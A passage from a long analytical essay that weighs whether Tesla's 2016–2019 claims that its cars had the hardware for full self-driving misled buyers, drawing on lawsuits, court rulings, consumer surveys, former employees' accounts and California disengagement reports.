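Migliaccio & Rathod make the fullest version of this case on behalf of David Waller, who bought the package in June 2020. They argue that as crashes, test results and official warnings accumulated, Tesla learned that its hardware could not do what the company had said. By the time Waller paid, Tesla had missed its cross-country date and changed the computer. One of the articles he relied on reported Musk's April 2020 remark that the functionality was "still looking good for this year" and that regulatory approval was "the big unknown". Yet LoSavio has given the US District Court evidence that Tesla had not applied to deploy a car above Level 2 in California.

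These kinds of evidence differ in strength. A missed date mostly shows that Musk was bad at predicting dates. Software can be late because it is hard to write, even if the cameras and computer are good enough. After several missed dates, though, a sensible company would at least ask whether the hardware was part of the problem. A new computer is more direct evidence about the hardware, but carmakers improve their parts all the time, and a better computer doesn't prove that the old one was inadequate.

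In March 2021 CJ Moore, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, told California officials that Musk's talk of reaching Level 5 by the end of the year did not match "engineering reality". Internal corrections like this sound the most damaging, but Moore was correcting a date. To show that the hardware statement was dishonest, a critic needs a document in which someone at Tesla doubted the equipment.

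A critic who takes this line also has to say when the change came. The earliest candidate is the end of 2017, when the first date for the cross-country demonstration passed. That date fits Musk's forecasts, since anyone who made another one after it ought to have explained what went wrong with the last, but it fits the hardware statement poorly, because a late demonstration is little evidence against that statement.

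In April 2019 Tesla began fitting a new computer, which it said "will enable full-self driving via future over-the-air software updates". Two months earlier it had told investors that cars with the old computer already had what they needed for full self-driving. If so, it is odd to credit the new one with making self-driving possible. A defender can fairly reply that Tesla may only have meant that the new computer would do the job sooner or better.

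From then on, the statement on the website reached new buyers whose cars had the new computer, known as Hardware 3, so doubts about the old computer did not make the claim false for them. But those doubts did mean that Tesla needed stronger evidence before making the claim. In 2016 Tesla was estimating for the first time how much computing self-driving would take. In 2019 it had reason to think that estimate was too low, but Musk still told investors that all cars then in production had the necessary hardware and that "all you need to do is improve the software". Having probably been wrong once, Tesla should have been more careful the second time, but it made the claim just as flatly. In April 2026 Musk said that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD", meaning driving with nobody watching the road. That is strong evidence that the 2019 claim was false,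 though not that Tesla knew it then.

If critics date the dishonesty from April 2019, they cannot say that Tesla deceived the original package's buyers when it took their money. Tesla had withdrawn that package in October 2018, so everyone who bought it in its first two years, including LoSavio, had already paid. Critics can argue for an earlier date. Tesla must have decided to build a new computer well before it put one in a car, and if it did so because its engineers thought the old one too weak, the dishonesty began while the original package was still on sale. Tesla's reasons for that decision are probably the most useful evidence the critics could find. Without them, an earlier date covers more buyers but has less support.

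### The duty to correct

Early buyers may have another complaint, about what Tesla failed to tell them after they had paid.

Suppose a man selling his house tells a buyer in March that the roof is sound, and believes it. In May, before they sign, he finds a leak. His statement in March was not a lie, but if he lets the buyer sign without mentioning the leak, he deceives him, because he knows the buyer is relying on that statement. Someone who learns that his earlier statement is false has a duty to correct it by telling the people who are still relying on it.

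If the man finds the leak a year after the sale, most people would probably think he owes the buyer less, since the deal is over. Tesla's deal with its early buyers was still open, because they had paid in full and kept relying on the hardware statement for as long as they waited for the software. A pre-sale therefore makes the duty stronger than an ordinary sale does.

Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy list questions common to all the buyers, including whether Tesla knew, or should have known, that its earlier statements were misleading and "failed to take steps adequate to correct" them, and whether it hid information that would have given a reasonable customer serious doubts. Both questions are about when the cars would drive themselves. The same reasoning applies at least as well to the hardware, because customers could see that a date had passed but not whether the computer was too weak.

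Tesla could easily have issued a correction. It only needed to delete or qualify one sentence for new customers, and it could have told existing owners in its newsletter. Owners who learned the truth could have asked for their money back, or stopped counting on the feature when deciding how long to keep the car.

Tesla's lawyers argue that LoSavio sued too late. They say that if he took the cross-country forecast as a promise, he should have known by December 2017 that it had failed, and his three years to sue ran out in December 2020. LoSavio says he discovered the deception in April 2022. A critic can use this argument against Tesla, because if a customer should have drawn conclusions from the missed date, the company should have drawn them sooner.

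A company that has come to doubt a claim should stop presenting it as certain, even if it has not learned that the claim is false. The best objection is that the duty to correct a statement begins only when the speaker learns that he was wrong, and Tesla may only have had doubts. A company could not function if it had to publish every disagreement among its engineers, but it can express less certainty without doing that or announcing that the claim is false.

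Tesla can also say that it corrected itself. From February 2019, its order page told customers that they had to supervise the features then available. Its lawyers told California officials much the same in 2020. But these corrections were about what the cars could do at the time, and did not change the claim about the hardware.

Musk made the plainest correction on an earnings call in January 2025, when he said "the honest answer" was that Tesla would have to upgrade the Hardware 3 computers of people who had bought the package. A defender can argue that Tesla makes good on its claims about the parts if it replaces the inadequate ones. This is a serious argument if the replacements arrive while the owners still have their cars. Migliaccio & Rathod wrote in June 2026 that Tesla had not carried out any of the promised upgrades.

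## The case that it was an honest bet, openly described

Tesla denies that it deceived anyone. In its November 2022 motion to dismiss the buyers' lawsuit, Tesla said its customers had bought early versions of features on a "march toward autonomous vehicles", understanding that software updates would keep improving them. On this account, customers joined a difficult bet that Tesla had openly described as one.

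To make this case, Tesla has to show that it was sincere, meaning that it believed the cars would one day drive themselves and intended to make that happen, and that it told buyers enough to judge the risk. Showing one doesn't establish the other, since a sincere inventor can fail to disclose that his machine has never run, and a swindler can print accurate warnings. Evidence of sincerity helps Tesla against the charges of lying and insincere promising, but it does not make a misleading web page less misleading.

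### What Tesla told its customers

Tesla's lawyers say the company told buyers it was selling a future capability. They emphasize the word "designed" in the website's claim that the system was "designed to be able" to make trips with no action from the driver. At a June 2024 hearing in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' case over Tesla's advertising, they argued that the word "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after software updates, not that they already could, according to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication.

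That is a good answer to the charge that Tesla sold the cars as already autonomous. But it fits badly with the 2022 motion, in which Tesla called the package a suite of driver-assistance features and said it was keeping its promise with each update. If "capability" means that the car will drive itself once the software arrives, Tesla made the promise its critics accuse it of making, and an update that still requires the driver to supervise does not fulfil it. The 2024 reading also depends on the cars already having good enough hardware, since a software update cannot replace the computer.

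Tesla also says it made the release expressly conditional. Its lawyers cited the website's condition about validation and regulatory approval, along with Musk's cautions. In the December 2015 interview in which he forecast self-driving within about two years, Musk warned that "production software is hard", especially software that must work on millions of roads in snow, rain and dust. In July 2016 he wrote that there would be "a significant time gap" before regulators approved true self-driving. On the launch call that October he said the system would run in "shadow mode", making decisions in the background without controlling the car, so that Tesla could collect statistics to satisfy regulators. The lawyers also cited *Young v. Tesla* (2022), in which a federal court in New Mexico rejected a fraud claim over similar statements because Tesla "was not making the absolute representation" that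 the buyer alleged.

Given all this, a buyer who complains only that the software came late has a weak case. But Musk's cautions, like the conditions on the website, covered only the software and the regulators, and his July 2016 post implied that the hardware was the easy part.

Tesla's third argument about disclosure is that it told drivers to supervise in its manuals and contracts. It told the US District Court that these documents made it "crystal clear" that the technology was for driver assistance. Tesla went further in February 2026, when it petitioned a Los Angeles court to overturn the DMV's finding of false advertising. It argued that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing the warnings, according to *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, a report by the German technology news site heise.

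Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court answered in 2025 that the manuals and contracts describe what the car can do now. An appeals court has since thrown out her order on another point, but her reasoning here still seems right. A driver who reads that he must watch the road today learns nothing about whether he will have to watch it in three years. The warnings matter far more to the complaint that Tesla encouraged drivers to trust the car too much than to the complaint that it sold them a future capability they were unlikely to get.

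Tesla's contract also weakens the argument. In the 2022 motion, Tesla said the buyers had no warranty claim, partly because they had not shown that the sales contract contained any statement about self-driving. It added that a statement made beforehand to induce someone to sign is not a warranty. The court later dismissed the warranty claims. Tesla may be right about warranty law, but if the contract did not describe the self-driving that LoSavio paid $3,000 for, he had to learn about it from Tesla's marketing, which makes it harder for Tesla to say he should have trusted the paperwork over the website.

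Defenders can add that early buyers got a lower price in return for taking a risk. By December 2022 Tesla was charging $15,000 for the package, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla says its self-driving technology may be a 'failure' — but not fraud* (2022). Someone who paid $3,000 in 2017 could reasonably see the difference as his reward for waiting. But a discount is fair payment for a risk only if the buyer knows what the risk is. Although LoSavio knew that the software did not exist yet, he could not weigh the chance that his car's computer would never be able to run it, because Tesla had told him that the car already had the hardware it needed.

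### Whether Tesla meant it

"Mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud," Tesla's lawyers wrote in the 2022 motion. This is legally sound. They cited a California ruling that courts have often refused to infer fraudulent intent just because someone later failed to perform. Electrek (2022) remarked on how cautious the lawyers' description was, and it is certainly more cautious than anything on the 2016 website. If Tesla had sold the package as a long-term aspiration, far fewer people would have a grievance, but it would probably have sold fewer packages.

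Also, the principle protects Tesla only against a charge of fraud. The buyers are suing for negligent misrepresentation too, which doesn't require them to prove that Tesla intended to deceive them. In May 2024 the US District Court let both kinds of claim go ahead where they concerned the hardware and cross-country statements.

Tesla's investment is better evidence of sincerity. A swindler would normally take the money and do as little as possible, whereas Tesla kept working. It replaced the computer and recruited employees as testers. In late December 2020 it released software for city streets to 200 owners, 54 of whom did not work for Tesla, choosing them partly for their safe driving records. In July 2021 it released a further test version to some owners. Transport Topics' *Tesla Clears Hurdle in Suit Over Self-Driving Tech* reported that in April 2024 Musk committed the company to a self-driving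 vehicle called the robotaxi. It would be strange for a company to stake so much on a technology it privately thought impossible. Tesla also stood to gain a great deal if it succeeded, which Ayres and Klass would count as strong evidence that it meant to succeed.

This makes it hard to believe that Tesla planned from the start to take the $3,000 and deliver nothing, but it does not show that Tesla had good grounds for what it said. Suppose a chemist spends his savings on a cure and sells bottles in advance, telling customers that the formula is finished and only needs approval. His spending is good evidence that he believes in the cure. But if he then has to change the formula twice, his customers are entitled to ask how he knew it was finished. Heavy investment can also give a company a reason to exaggerate, because it needs money and public confidence to keep going.

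Much of this work also came after Tesla withdrew the original package in October 2018, so it is weaker evidence of what the company believed when it sold that package. The recruitment of testers in September 2018 is closer in time and supports Tesla.

In May 2019, when someone on Twitter asked about the coast-to-coast drive, Musk replied that Tesla "could have gamed" it the year before. A defender can reasonably say that a company bent on fooling the public would have staged the drive, and that Musk chose the embarrassment of a missed deadline instead. But in the same post he said Tesla would make the drive that year, and it did not. The buyers' lawyers also allege that Tesla carefully prepared its 2016 video, although the US District Court dismissed the claim based on the video because the car in it really was driving itself.

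The best judicial support for Musk's sincerity comes from a lawsuit by investors. Two pension funds from Oakland County, Michigan, alleged that Tesla and Musk had misled shareholders about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal of the case. They held that at least four of Musk's eight forecasts were clearly opinions, and that the funds had not alleged facts showing that he didn't honestly believe them. The funds relied on Tesla's letters to California's regulators in late 2020 and March 2021, which were much more cautious than Musk. The judges answered that the letters could not show that his earlier statements were false when he made them. Tesla had also told the regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", which could explain how he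 sincerely predicted the wrong date.

The funds' other evidence also failed to persuade the judges. The funds quoted unnamed witnesses, but the judges found these accounts too vague about what Musk knew and when. The funds also pointed out that he had sold a large share of his stock. The judges thought his need for cash to buy Twitter was a plausible innocent explanation.

This ruling does not establish that Musk was sincere. Before investors can obtain a company's internal documents, American law requires them to allege facts that strongly suggest intent to deceive or extreme recklessness, and the funds failed to do that. The period the case covers also begins after Tesla withdrew the original package. The judges considered statements about safety, timing and what the cars could already do, but did not decide whether Tesla had grounds for saying the hardware was sufficient.

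The ruling helps Tesla less on disclosure. The judges gave weight to Tesla's repeated warnings to investors that progress might be slower than planned because the technology was "highly complex" and still evolving. Tesla could have warned its customers as plainly as it later warned its investors.

### The regulator's long silence

The DMV opened an investigation into Tesla's advertising in May 2021. In December 2023 Tesla argued that the agency had known about the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving Capability since 2016, and had never objected. It repeated this argument in its 2026 petition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla said it had relied on the DMV's "implicit approval" of the names.

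This argument is better than it first sounds. The DMV decides which companies may test and deploy self-driving cars in California, so it was better placed than almost anyone to notice a misleading name. If it waited more than four years after the package went on sale to open an investigation, Tesla could fairly conclude that its choice of names was acceptable, or at least not outrageous. It also seems unfair to punish a company for something the authorities had tolerated for years without comment.

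Electrek's *Tesla says DMV disregarded 'Full Self-Driving' lie for so long* (2023) mocked the idea that there is "a statute of limitations on misleading people", but its more serious objection was that Tesla talks about self-driving when selling cars and about driver assistance when regulators ask for data. Companies that test self-driving cars in California have to report how often a human takes over, and Tesla avoided this by calling its system driver assistance. If the DMV left Tesla alone because it accepted that description, its inaction is little evidence that it also accepted the very different one Tesla gave buyers.

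Tesla also could not have relied on the DMV's silence about Full Self-Driving when it chose its words in October 2016, because that silence came later. The DMV tolerated only the two names. As far as the public record shows, it never had Tesla's engineering estimates for the hardware statement, and a regulator's failure to object does not excuse a company for telling a customer something untrue about his car. So the argument gives Tesla a reason to ask the DMV for leniency, and some evidence that it saw nothing wrong with the names, but it has almost no bearing on what the company owed LoSavio.

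In the same answer, Tesla claimed that California's rules restrict speech that is "truthful and nonmisleading", which the US Constitution protects. That defence works only if the advertising was truthful, so it is not evidence of truthfulness.

### Whether anyone was confused

In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's names were misleading. In its petition, Tesla calls this decision "deeply flawed" (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). One of its main complaints is that the DMV never proved any Californian consumers were actually confused.

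The DMV probably only had to show that Tesla's claim was likely to mislead, which is the usual legal test. Judge Juliet Cox used similar terms, writing that "a reasonable consumer likely would believe" that a car with Full Self-Driving Capability can travel safely without a driver's constant attention, according to the Daily Dot. WardsAuto reported that the DMV had also shown her complaints from users. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* adds that a poll by Tesla's expert found about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names.

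Outside the law, the argument is stronger. If Tesla had sold the package for years and hardly anyone had misunderstood it, that would be a good reason to doubt that the wording was deceptive. A few customers testified in the buyers' lawsuit that they took the hardware statement for puffery, so Tesla did not mislead them.

But the petition is about whether people think the car can drive itself today. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) concerns advertising from May 2021 onwards. Someone who ordered a Model S in 2017 could have understood that he had to steer it and still been wrong about what it would later be able to do. The decision is relevant to him only because the advertising the DMV condemned includes the sentence about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which was already on Tesla's website in January 2017.

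Tesla makes a related argument in the buyers' lawsuit, that nobody has shown that all the buyers saw the hardware statement. By its figures, more than 11 million people visited its website in December 2019, but only about 14,000 opened the Autopilot page and about 1,000 read the 2016 blog post. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because most visitors were presumably not there to buy the package. But the Ninth Circuit agreed with Tesla in October 2026, without deciding whether the statement was false, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes. The buyers have since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

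Tesla is right that the hardware statement cannot have misled a buyer who never saw it. But the argument undermines its claim to have described the bet openly, because the condition about validation and approval was further down the same page. If few buyers opened the page, few read the condition there. For sales from February 2019, Tesla can point instead to the order page, where it stated conditions and told drivers to supervise. For buyers of the original package, it has to rely much more on the Autopilot page, where anyone reading from the top in early 2017 came to the hardware statement first.

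## What buyers understood they were paying for

Most of the research on how drivers understand these systems is about what the car does today, not what it will do later, because much of it comes from safety organizations worried about crashes. Some of it supports Tesla's case, but very little covers people who paid in advance.

### What the names suggest

In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, ran a telephone survey about the names of five Level 2 systems. According to Teoh's *What's in a name?* (2020), a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers were each asked about two of the names. The interviewers gave no brand or description and asked whether it would be safe to do various things while the system was on. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48 percent thought it would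 be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33 percent or fewer for the other names, such as Super Cruise and ProPilot Assist. Six percent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot, twice the figure for the others.

Few drivers in the IIHS survey had used a Level 2 system, so it measures what a name suggests to someone who knows nothing else about the product. People about to spend $8,000 on Tesla's two packages usually knew much more. IIHS also did not test the name Full Self-Driving. The survey is good evidence that a name can raise expectations, but it does not reliably show what Tesla's early customers expected.

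In October 2018, 40 percent of Americans surveyed by AAA, the American motoring association, expected systems "with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist" to be able to drive the car by themselves (*What's In A Name?*, 2018). AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion* gives the sample as 1,003 drivers. The question combined three companies' names, so the result doesn't show how much of the confusion was due to Tesla's. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: 'Apprehension' Up Over Autonomous Vehicles* reports a figure of 22 percent in a later AAA survey. That survey asked whether the car could drive itself "without any supervision", which may account for some of the fall.

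In June 2022, the market research company J.D. Power (2022) showed 4,000 vehicle owners descriptions of different kinds of automation and asked them to choose the term that fitted each one best. "Full self-driving" was the most popular term for a car that does all the driving for a whole trip, needs no human on hand, and can travel empty. Twenty percent chose it, and another 50 percent chose "full automation", "driverless", "self-driving" or "autonomous". Only 4 percent chose "full self-driving" for a car that helps with speed and steering while the driver stays attentive, which is what Tesla's customers had.

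The car in the first description is much like the one on Tesla's 2016 web page, which would drop its owner at the door and then park itself. So ordinary car owners who picked the phrase mostly used it as Tesla originally had. Hardly any used it for driver assistance, which is how Tesla's lawyers described the package five months later.

The survey has weaknesses. J.D. Power recruited respondents from an online panel, not at random, and by 2022 they may have learned what the phrase meant from Tesla's advertising. In another part of the survey, 56 percent classed driver-assistance technology already on sale as fully automated, so a defender of Tesla could argue that the public has no settled idea of what these terms mean. But the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (2025) that developers and regulators, including Tesla, broadly agree on the proper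 meaning of "self-driving", and reserve it for vehicles that let the people using them stop paying attention.

In a larger 2025 survey, the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report asked more than 8,000 American consumers about Full Self-Driving. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Is Deeply Unpopular, Survey Shows* (2025), 48 percent thought it should be illegal, 35 percent said it made them less likely to buy a Tesla, and 14 percent said it made them more likely. But the researchers described the system and its expected use before asking, so the survey doesn't show what people would have taken the name to mean.

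### What owners knew about their cars

The survey most favourable to Tesla is of its own customers. In November 2016 it published an online poll of 675 Tesla owners in Germany, 98 percent of whom said they understood that the driver must keep control at all times when using Autopilot. According to *Tesla to Germany* (Korosec, 2016), Tesla commissioned the poll because the German motor transport authority had called the name Autopilot misleading. The authority had also written to Tesla owners in October saying that Autopilot required their full attention, so some of them may have learned the right answer from the letter. Still, with a figure as high as 98 percent, it would be hard to argue that many owners in 2016 thought their cars were already driving themselves.

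Knowing the rule did not always make owners follow it. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems. Forty-two percent of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their system as self-driving, compared with 53 percent of Super Cruise users and 12 percent of ProPILOT Assist users. People can be comfortable doing something they know the manual forbids, so the 42 percent had not necessarily misunderstood the product. The high figure for Super Cruise suggests that the name Autopilot is not the main cause, although General Motors designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving. The researchers warn that the three groups of owners differ and that the results may not apply more widely.

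By 2022 many owners with the FSD package knew its limits from experience. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 Tesla drivers that year, 82 percent of whom had the test version of the city-driving software. Tesla had told its testers by email that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Twenty-five interviewees said it made driving harder work, and nineteen said it made driving more stressful. The interviewees were hardly typical, since the researchers recruited them from online Tesla communities and 30 percent were engineers. The paper analyses how they drove, but not what they had expected when they paid.

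The poll by Tesla's expert in the California DMV's case is more relevant because it asked buyers. A third of them were at least partly confused, which would probably count as a significant minority under the FTC's test. But the case was about what the cars could do at the time, so the poll does not show how many people had paid for something they were unlikely to get.

### How far the conditions corrected the impression

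Accurate explanations may not be enough to tell buyers what a driving system does, which would weaken the defense that Tesla's buyers did not have to rely on the name because the website and manuals explained the product. An experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety shows why. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, gave 90 drivers a short introduction to the same Level 2 system, in a Cadillac with its logos removed. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasized what the system could do, and half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the same safety information, and neither contained anything false.

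Nearly everyone understood they had to keep paying attention. But the AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to believe the car would avoid vehicles to its sides, although all the materials said it could not. These drivers were also more willing to take risks such as talking on a phone, and many of the differences persisted after a 31-mile drive. Singer and Jenness changed the name and the emphasis together, so they cannot tell which mattered more. The distinction hardly matters for Tesla, because its web page had both a bold name and a bold description.

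The experiment suggests that Tesla's customers could have read every condition and still come away too confident. How confident they were would depend partly on what the conditions said. Tesla argued in court that the website's statements about validation and regulatory approval corrected any false impression left by the hardware statement. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument because a buyer could believe both.

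The condition about approval surely does not correct the hardware claim, because the two do not conflict. It makes the claim more believable, since there would be little point in waiting for permission to use something the car could never do. To correct the impression, Tesla would have had to say that the cameras or the computer might prove inadequate.

Judge Lin also left open whether the condition itself misled buyers into blaming regulators for a technical delay. If it did, that might excuse the buyers for waiting so long to sue.

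Tesla named both software validation and local regulatory approval as hurdles, but it mentioned only regulatory approval when it explained why it could not give a date. An owner who returned to the page in 2018 to see why his car still could not drive itself would have found regulators given as the reason, though Tesla had not applied for that approval in California. The video on Tesla's website also gave the impression that the obstacle was legal. Its voice-over said that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". One CleanTechnica reader, Matthew Berg, recalled that he first heard of Full Self-Driving through this video, and that the warning to keep your hands on the wheel was in an endnote in tiny grey type.

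A reasonable objection to this reading is that an attentive owner could have guessed that the software was not ready. Tesla also wrote that approval might "vary widely by jurisdiction", so if regulators had been the only obstacle, he would have expected the feature to appear in some places before others, but it appeared nowhere. This would not have helped him before he paid, however, and it would have led him to suspect the software, not the computer.

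Buyers from February 2019 got a better warning, because Tesla now required billions of miles of reliable driving first, which was plainly a technical hurdle. But Fortune (2020) found that some car publications were calling the software "fully autonomous" even though Tesla explicitly said it was not.

### What the buyers themselves have said

The buyers' lawyers have not yet produced a survey of what Tesla's customers understood. Instead, their marketing expert, Gerald Goldhaber, gave the court his opinion that the hardware statement would be important to an ordinary buyer of the package because it was a clear promise about the product's central feature, Tesla repeated it through several channels, and Tesla and Musk were credible. He added that people would not have spent thousands of dollars on the package if they had known that the cars could not drive themselves.

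Judge Lin accepted this as enough to let the buyers sue together, noting Goldhaber's forty-seven years of experience and that the law did not require a survey at that stage. The appeals court has since overturned her order because of the question of who had seen the statement, not what it meant. Goldhaber's reasoning is plausible, but he inferred what buyers thought from what Tesla told them, which any reader of the page can do. He also claimed that the statement mattered to people who bought only Enhanced Autopilot. Judge Lin was not convinced, because he had not explained why someone paying for features such as automatic parking would care about hardware for full self-driving.

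Tesla's best evidence is the testimony of customers who took the hardware statement for puffery. Judge Lin set it aside because the legal test is how a reasonable person would understand the claim, which a few individuals cannot settle. Their testimony deserves more weight outside the law. If they paid for the package while discounting the hardware statement, they were probably taking a gamble in return for a lower price or backing a company they liked, which is how Tesla's defenders describe early customers in general. But there were few of them, and it was Tesla that relied on their testimony.

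Other buyers expected much more. LoSavio expected the software within a year or two. Zachary Shahan, who runs CleanTechnica and has covered Tesla for almost fifteen years, bought the package for a Model 3 in mid-2019. In CleanTechnica's *What's the Status of Class Action Lawsuit on Tesla Full Self Driving?*, he doubts that many buyers thought they could sleep at the wheel on the first day, and he thinks the disclaimers would make such a complaint unreasonable. But he had heard Musk say that the software would be "feature complete" by the end of the year, that the cars would gain value, and that they would soon earn money for their owners. He says his own car has earned "exactly $0".

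LoSavio is trying to win a lawsuit, and Shahan was writing after more than six years of disappointment, so both may remember their hopes as firmer than they were. Still, they agree that neither thought he was buying a car that could already drive itself, and that both expected it to do so fairly soon. Shahan does not list the hardware statement among his reasons for buying. He was relying on Musk's forecasts, though these could come true only if the car had the right equipment.

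### A survey that would settle it

Tesla's sales records should identify everyone who paid for the FSD package before it disappeared from the order page in October 2018. Researchers could ask a random sample of them what they thought they were buying, when they expected to use it, and whether they had considered that the car might need a new computer. The question about the computer would have to come last, because it would influence the other answers. The results would still be open to doubt, since people are bad at remembering what they expected ten years ago and some buyers hope for a refund. Researchers could check the answers against emails to Tesla and posts on owners' forums from 2017.

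An experiment would not depend on buyers' memories. Researchers could show people shopping for expensive electric cars the text of the January 2017 page, under the name of an invented carmaker. Some would read the original. Others would read a version in which the company said only that it believed the hardware was sufficient, and warned that it might have to replace the computer. The researchers would then ask everyone how likely the car was to ever drive itself, what might prevent it, and whether they would pay $3,000 for the package.

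If readers of the original rarely saw the hardware as a risk, and readers of the cautious version were much less willing to pay, there would be strong evidence that the flat wording misled buyers about something that mattered to them. If the two groups answered alike, Tesla's claim that it sold an openly described bet would be much more plausible. Testing a further version without the conditions about validation and approval would show whether those conditions made buyers more careful or only gave them someone else to blame for the delay.

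The experiment's main weakness is that Musk would not be running the invented company. Goldhaber thought Musk's standing was one reason buyers took the hardware statement seriously, and it may also be why a few customers did not.

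## What Tesla knew when it made the claims

Buyers' expectations help to show whether Tesla misled them, but whether anyone at Tesla lied or spoke carelessly depends on what Musk and his engineers believed at the time of each sale, and on the tests they had run. Tesla's engineering estimates from 2016 are not public, so the available evidence is the accounts of former employees, sworn testimony from a lawsuit over a fatal crash, and Tesla's correspondence with the California DMV.

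### Doubts inside the company

In December 2021 the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with 19 people who had worked on Autopilot. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reprinted it in full as *Inside Tesla as Elon Musk pushed an unflinching vision for self-driving cars*.

In mid-2015, Musk met his engineering managers to plan the second version of Autopilot. Hal Ockerse, one of the managers, wanted to add a chip and other hardware that would monitor the system's parts and provide backup if one stopped working. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said Musk rejected this because it would slow the project down. A car that drives with nobody watching needs some kind of backup, since no human is ready to take over. If the account is right, Musk had heard a serious argument for more hardware over a year before he said the cars had all they needed, but this does not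 show that he accepted it.

The engineers also disagreed about sensors. Musk argued that because people drive with two eyes, a car should manage with cameras alone. Some engineers also wanted radar and other sensors for heavy rain, snow and bright sunshine. Eight former Autopilot engineers told the reporters that the comparison with eyes was deeply flawed. Others had sided with Musk, because radar was not always accurate and its data was hard to reconcile with the cameras'. Amnon Shashua, who runs Mobileye, a former Tesla supplier, thought that cameras alone could eventually work. Musk's view was respectable, which makes it easier to believe that he held it, but nothing on the website indicated that it was disputed.

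In October 2016, the month of the announcement, Tesla hired Duc Vu, a radar expert, and began developing its own radar. This suggests that the choice of sensors was still open when Tesla told buyers that their cars had the full set, though it doesn't prove that Tesla thought the radar already in the car was too weak.

The announcement surprised the engineering team, according to two people who worked on the project, and some of the team felt Musk was promising something impossible. Two former employees said Sterling Anderson, who led Autopilot, told sales and marketing staff not to call the technology "autonomous" or "self-driving" because those terms would mislead the public.

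This is the closest thing to public evidence that people at Tesla doubted the claim when Musk made it, but it is weak. The anonymous sources were recalling events from five years earlier. They did not say whether the impossible part was the hardware, the software or Level 5 itself, or whether anyone told Musk. Anderson's warning was about vocabulary. The team's surprise may be the most useful detail, because it suggests that Musk had not agreed on the wording with the people who had to build the system.

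### The demonstration video

According to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023), Musk emailed the Autopilot team after 2 a.m., about a week before the launch, to stress the importance of the hands-off drive in the video Tesla would release with the announcement. He also dictated the video's opening text, which told viewers that the car was driving itself.

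In July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about how the team made Tesla's video promoting self-driving. The lawsuit concerned a 2018 crash that killed Walter Huang, an Apple engineer. *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* (Jin, 2023) reports that, according to Elluswamy, the team used 3D mapping on a fixed route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took control during test runs, and a test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot when the team tried to show the car parking with nobody in it. Customers' cars had no such map, and Elluswamy agreed that the video did not show what a production car could do. He said its purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system".

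That is a reasonable purpose, since carmakers often show prototypes and someone who paid in 2016 knew that the feature was not ready. The US District Court dismissed the buyers' claim about the video in May 2024, partly because the car was driving itself, even if badly, and partly because the video included no promise tied to a particular date.

The caption was true but misleading, which makes it a good example of a palter. Viewers would naturally assume the film showed what the car could do on an ordinary trip. Tesla did not mention the map or the failed runs, which buyers needed to know about to judge how long they might wait for the feature. Tesla's team knew about both. Public accounts do not establish whether Musk knew how often drivers had intervened, though he had asked for the demonstration and followed it closely.

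The video is much weaker evidence about the hardware statement, because it doesn't show that anyone thought the cameras or the computer were inadequate. The car completed the route with the equipment Tesla was about to sell, and the team may honestly have found that encouraging.

### The test miles

Tesla's yearly reports to California give a rough measure of its progress. They list the miles its test cars drove autonomously on public roads and every "disengagement", when the human has to take over because the system fails or seems unsafe.

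For 2016, Tesla reported 550 autonomous miles and 182 disengagements, all in October and November, according to BloombergNEF. Electrek counted 168 disengagements in the same report. Harris found in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that all but a handful of the disengagements came from four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly during the filming of a promotional video. Electrek's *Tesla had 4 self-driving Model X prototypes last year* cites a source who said most of the miles were for Tesla's demonstration videos. Tesla reported no autonomous miles for 2017 or 2018, and 12.2 miles for 2019.

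The table compares these figures with those of Waymo and Cruise, two companies with large test programs. Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving project, and Cruise belonged to General Motors. The later Waymo figures are from Waymo (2019), and the Cruise figures are from a copy of a Verge article, *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*.

| Year | Tesla's miles | Tesla's miles per disengagement | Comparison | Its miles | Its miles per disengagement |
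|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 550 | 3 | Waymo | 635,868 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 0 | none to count | Waymo | 352,000 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 0 | none to count | Waymo | 1.2 million | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 12.2 | no disengagements | Cruise | 831,040 | 12,221 |

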